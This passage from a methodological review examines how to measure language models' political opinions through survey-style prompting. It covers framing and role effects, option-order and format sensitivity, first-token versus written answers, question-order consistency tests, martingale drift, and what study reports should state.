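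To see whether the wording of the instruction produced this result, they repeated 92 questions under five other framings. Three reworded the instruction to answer as a voter, one dropped the role, and one asked the model to answer as a language model. They measured agreement with the original answers by Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

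Across 33 models, the average kappa was about 0.7 both with reworded instructions and without the role, and it stayed above 0.6 when the models answered as language models. If a model supported half the proposals and opposed half under each of the two framings being compared, chance agreement would be 50%, and a kappa of 0.7 would mean the same answer on 85% of questions.

This is good evidence of a stable default, with two reservations. It covers only the 33 models that took a position on at least half of the questions under every framing, and excludes the ten that did not. Every framing also asked for a closed answer, so the test covers changes in the instruction but not a switch to free writing.

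The models' answers were also fairly one-sided. Aldahoul and colleagues scored each conservative answer as +1 and each liberal one as −1, then took the variance of each respondent's answers. The variance is 1 when a respondent gives equal numbers of each, and it falls as the answers become more one-sided. The models averaged 0.60, close to the 0.61 for strong partisans, while the median voter had 0.79. A variance of 0.60 corresponds to about 82% of answers on one side, and 0.79 to about 73%.

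Much of the political leaning seems to come from instruction tuning. In three model families, the base versions were mostly near the political centre and gave a near-even mix of liberal and conservative answers. The instruction-tuned versions in all three families were closer to strong Democrats and gave more one-sided answers. Describing a model as many speakers may therefore suit base models better, although even they usually kept the same answer when the researchers reversed the options.

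Aldahoul and colleagues call these patterns "role-conditioned". For example, GLM 5 Turbo was among the most liberal models when it answered as a voter, near the centre of the scale as a Supreme Court justice, and among the most conservative models as a member of Congress. The questions changed along with the role, so the role may not explain the whole difference, but a single score for this model's politics would still be misleading.

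A model's default can also be stable on one question and unstable on another. In *Polyglots or Multitudes?*, Labat, Ollion and Yvon (2026) put questions from the European Values Study to more than 30 models, asking each question independently and taking the most probable option as the answer. They used every combination of 120 option orders, eight languages, two kinds of option label and three prompt endings, which made 5,760 versions of each question. In a first round of ten questions, only seven models gave their most common answer in more than 40% of versions, where chance would give 20%.

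The most consistent model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, gave its most common answer in 59% of versions on average. The figure rose to 77% when Labat and colleagues merged the five options into agree, neutral and disagree. Consistency varied widely between questions. On taxes for the environment, the entropy of the merged answers was 0.11 bits, so nearly every version produced the same answer. On putting work before leisure, it was 1.56 bits, close to the maximum of 1.585, so the answers were split almost evenly among the three options. It would be reasonable to report a default answer for this model on environmental taxes, but not on work and leisure.

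### Answers as products of the format

Even a stable answer may result from the multiple-choice format. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, tested ten chatbots at temperature 0 on the 62 statements of the Political Compass Test, an online questionnaire with no neutral option. When the prompt listed the options without insisting on a choice, four models never gave a usable answer, and even the most compliant model gave none for about a quarter of the statements. Of the 100 unusable replies the researchers examined, 95 included a statement that the model could not express an opinion. They argue that if a model takes a side only when forced, the side it takes is weak evidence about the model.

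GPT-3.5 also contradicted itself on 23 of the 62 statements across ten paraphrases of the instruction. For example, it agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when asked for its "thoughts" but disagreed when asked for its "view". On 19 statements, GPT-3.5 mostly agreed in the multiple-choice format but mostly disagreed when asked to write something like a blog post. A Mistral model did the same on 23 statements. No statement moved from disagreement to agreement, so one of the formats probably pushes answers in the same direction whatever the topic.

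The models may still have a broad political leaning. Both stayed in the left-libertarian quadrant of the test under all ten paraphrases, although their positions moved by more than the distance between Joe Biden's and Donald Trump's. Röttger and colleagues place the models somewhere between having a single stable persona and having an unlimited set of characters, and recommend making only "local" claims about their opinions, limited to the setting tested.

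Maximum-probability chains usually take the answer from the first token after the question, which may not match the answer the model would write out. *My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) compared models' most probable option letters with their written answers to 414 Pew opinion questions. The two differed in up to 66% of cases for Llama-2-7B-Chat. The rate was much lower for the 70-billion-parameter version, and refusals explained only part of the mismatches.

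One of their tests is directly relevant to chains, whose transcripts are full of lines like "Answer: C". When the prompt contained a dummy example ending in that line, the 70-billion-parameter model's first-token choice was C about 85% of the time, compared with 32% when the prompt used a plain instruction to begin with a letter. The model's written answers after the same example were more evenly spread, so the first-token measurement exaggerated the effect.

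*Look at the Text* (2024), a follow-up, found that written answers were also more robust than first-token answers to changes in the prompt. The two methods were about equally robust in only one model, where the first token usually matched the written answer. The mismatch is not universal. In the newer Qwen3 model that Kang tested, tokens other than the two answer labels never had more than about two ten-millionths of the probability, and sampled answers agreed with the recorded probabilities in spot checks. But nearly all the recorded probabilities were close to 0 or 1, so they can match what the model would write and still contain little information about a distribution of opinions.

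### The comparison with people

An order effect alone cannot show that a model lacks a stable leaning, because people have opinions even though their answers also shift with question order.

The comparison fails because the variety in answers comes mostly from different sources. In the poll on Clinton and Gore, question order shifted Clinton's rating from 50% to 57%. Assuming two groups of equal size, that shift explains only about 0.5% of the variance in answers about him, or 0.035² / (0.535 × 0.465). In a set of maximum-probability chains that differ only in question order, order explains all of the variance in answers.

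People are also under pressure to be consistent. Aldahoul and colleagues mention the discomfort of holding conflicting views, loyalty to a political group and concern for reputation. A model has none of these, so any consistency in its answers is a by-product of its training. The consistency is no less real, but there is less reason to expect the model to take the same position in a new setting, so researchers have to test whether it does.

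### Five checks

1. **Compare the chain with independent questioning.** Use the same opening instruction and save the probabilities. If every answer matches the chain, the history has not changed the recorded answers, and the chain is a list of defaults. Where they differ, the fresh answer is the better evidence of the default, and the difference shows the effect of the history.

2. **Plant opposite answers, then random ones.** An answer that stays the same after a planted Yes and a planted No is a candidate for a stable leaning. One that follows the planted answer describes how the model continues a given respondent. If random histories have the same effect as coherent ones, the cause is probably the format and not the content of the answers. Armstrong adds a useful control by averaging over instructions that mention Yes and No in opposite orders.

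3. **Reverse the question order.** If both orders give the same profile, that change of order is not a source of variety. If they give different ones, the difference shows how sensitive the answers are to order. With a longer history, the researcher can keep every earlier answer and shuffle only their order. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) does this 50 times per prediction and measures how much the next answer's probability varies. Its models, which had further training on psychology experiments, hardly reacted to the order of unrelated similarity judgements. They did react in a task where each new offer depended on the previous answer, as they should. Follow-up questions in a survey have the same kind of dependence, so this check suits only questions that could sensibly come in any order.

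4. **Shuffle the options and swap their labels.** If the answer stays with the same option text, the label did not decide it. If it stays with the same letter or position, the chain has recorded a habit of the format. In Kang's experiment, exchanging the letters A and B changed at least one of two measures of order sensitivity by more than 0.3 in eight of 13 question pairs.

5. **Multiply out both question orders.** This tests whether p(a₁)p(a₂ | a₁) equals p(a₂)p(a₁ | a₂), as it must if both orders come from one joint distribution.

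### The order test in numbers

A language model cannot fail the last check when the questions are asked in only one order. *Inconsistencies in Masked Language Models* (2023) explains why. Two yes/no questions have four combinations of answers, whose probabilities add up to 1, so three numbers determine the joint distribution. Asking the questions in one order gives exactly three: the probability of Yes to the first question, and the probability of Yes to the second after each possible first answer. Reversing the order gives three more, which can conflict with the first three.

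Suppose a model gives the following probabilities for the questions on religious services and Sunday closing.

| Services, Sunday closing | Services asked first | Sunday closing asked first |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, Yes | 0.60 × 0.70 = 0.42 | 0.50 × 0.90 = 0.45 |
| Yes, No | 0.60 × 0.30 = 0.18 | 0.50 × 0.40 = 0.20 |
| No, Yes | 0.40 × 0.30 = 0.12 | 0.50 × 0.10 = 0.05 |
| No, No | 0.40 × 0.70 = 0.28 | 0.50 × 0.60 = 0.30 |

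The model fails the test, but not badly. The total variation distance between the columns is half of 0.03 + 0.02 + 0.07 + 0.02, or 7%. Comparing only the (Yes, Yes) row would have missed the largest difference. *CONTESTS* (2024) gives an extreme invented case in which one order implies a probability of 0.81 for a pair of words and the other implies 0.01.

Real models can be far from consistent across question orders. For one pair of questions, Kang's model gave (Yes, Yes) a probability of 0.387 and (No, No) 0.613 in one order, but gave (No, No) a probability of 1.000 in the other. These figures average two ways of assigning the letters A and B. Kang's separate results imply that, in the first order, (Yes, Yes) had a probability of about 68% under one assignment and 9% under the other. With maximum-probability selection, changing only the question order and the letter assignment would therefore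 produce one respondent who answers Yes twice and three who answer No twice.

A failure means that the two sets of answers cannot both describe one fixed distribution of opinions. It does not mean that the model has broken the rules of probability, since the two orders are different texts. Related work suggests that trained models will rarely be perfectly consistent. In *Probability Consistency in Large Language Models*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2025) prove that the overall probability of a text need not depend on the order in which a model predicts its tokens. They then trained versions of GPT-2 on scientific writing in forward, backward and shuffled order. The forward and backward versions largely agreed, but the shuffled ones deviated strongly from both. Because the experiment reordered tokens rather than questions, it does not show how large the error should be in a survey.

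Passing the test does not prove that a model has opinions, because a model that answers No to everything with near certainty, in any order, also passes. Kang therefore recommends looking at the probabilities first, and calls a question pair saturated if more than half of its recorded positions give one answer a probability above 0.99. People can fail the test too, as the poll on Clinton and Gore shows, so failing does not prove that a model has no opinions.

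### Drift when a model repeats its answer

In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied a simpler chain, in which a model repeatedly answers the same multiple-choice question with its earlier answers in the prompt. They sampled each answer and calculated the exact probability of every option at each step.

Their test of a stable belief is the martingale property. If θₙ stands for the model's probabilities after n answers, the property requires

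E[θₙ₊ₖ | first n answers] = θₙ

for every n and k. The average of the model's later probabilities, taken over all the answers it might give in the meantime, must equal its probabilities now. The reasoning is that a model's own answer contains no new information about the question, so it should not move the probabilities in a predictable direction.

Suppose a model gives option A a probability of 0.60. If this rises to 0.70 after the model answers A and falls to 0.45 after it answers B, the expected value is 0.60 × 0.70 + 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.60, and the model passes. If the probability instead stays at 0.60 after the model answers B, the expected value is 0.66, and the model drifts towards A on average although it has learned nothing. A model can pass even if individual chains move a long way and settle at different probabilities, provided the movements cancel out on average.

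In an example with Llama-3.1-8B, the average probabilities shifted over roughly the first five answers and then levelled off. Kim and colleagues reduced this early drift by starting the chain with a few seed answers sampled in separate prompts, and by training the model to make its early probabilities match its later ones. Both methods also worked across 50 questions from three tests of knowledge and reasoning, on Llama and a second model, OLMo-3-7B.

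Kim and colleagues' accuracy figures cast doubt on their interpretation of the settled probabilities as the model's true belief. On commonsense questions, Llama was right 78% of the time when asked directly but only 50% of the time when they took its answer from a long chain without seeds. Those chains often settled on a different answer from the one the model would have given when asked directly. With five seed answers, accuracy returned to 78%. Kim and colleagues also note that levelling off is necessary for the martingale property but does not prove it, and that a coherent sequence of answers can still be wrong.

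The experiment repeated a single question and used questions with correct answers, so it does not measure drift in an opinion survey. The same idea applies to two different questions. The probability of a Yes to the second question, averaged over the model's own answers to the first, should equal the probability of a Yes when the second question is asked alone. In the invented table above, the probability of a Yes on Sunday closing is 0.42 + 0.12 = 54% when the question comes second and 50% when it comes first, a drift of 4 points. This check needs only one question order and one extra fresh prompt that asks the second question alone.

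### What a report should state

A reader can judge a study of this kind only if the report includes the following.

- **The exact model and version, and whether it is a base or an instruction-tuned model.** A newer release is not a safe substitute. In *Probable but Not Valid*, the newest model scored clearly lower than an earlier one in five of ten product lines.
- **The full prompt.** This includes the opening instruction, the form in which earlier answers appear, and whether the history is complete or partial.
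- **The selection rule and its settings.** When Röttger and colleagues reviewed 12 studies that used the Political Compass Test, eight did not report how they had generated the answers.
- **The starting conditions.** The report should give their number, the weight of each one in the sample, any answers the researcher planted, and how many different profiles resulted.
- **What the model did before the researcher forced a choice.** That means the refusal rate, the total probability of the listed options before renormalising, and a comparison with written answers for at least some questions.
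- **The results of the five checks, question by question.** An average can hide one answer that never changes and another that changes with every prompt.
- **The human comparison, if the report makes claims about people.** It should name the population and year, and compare correlations and whole profiles as well as answer shares.
- **Which of the four claims the evidence supports.** "The model chose Yes on Sunday closing in 22 of 24 combinations of wording, question order and option order" is a claim that a chain study can support. "The model believes that shops should close on Sundays" is not.
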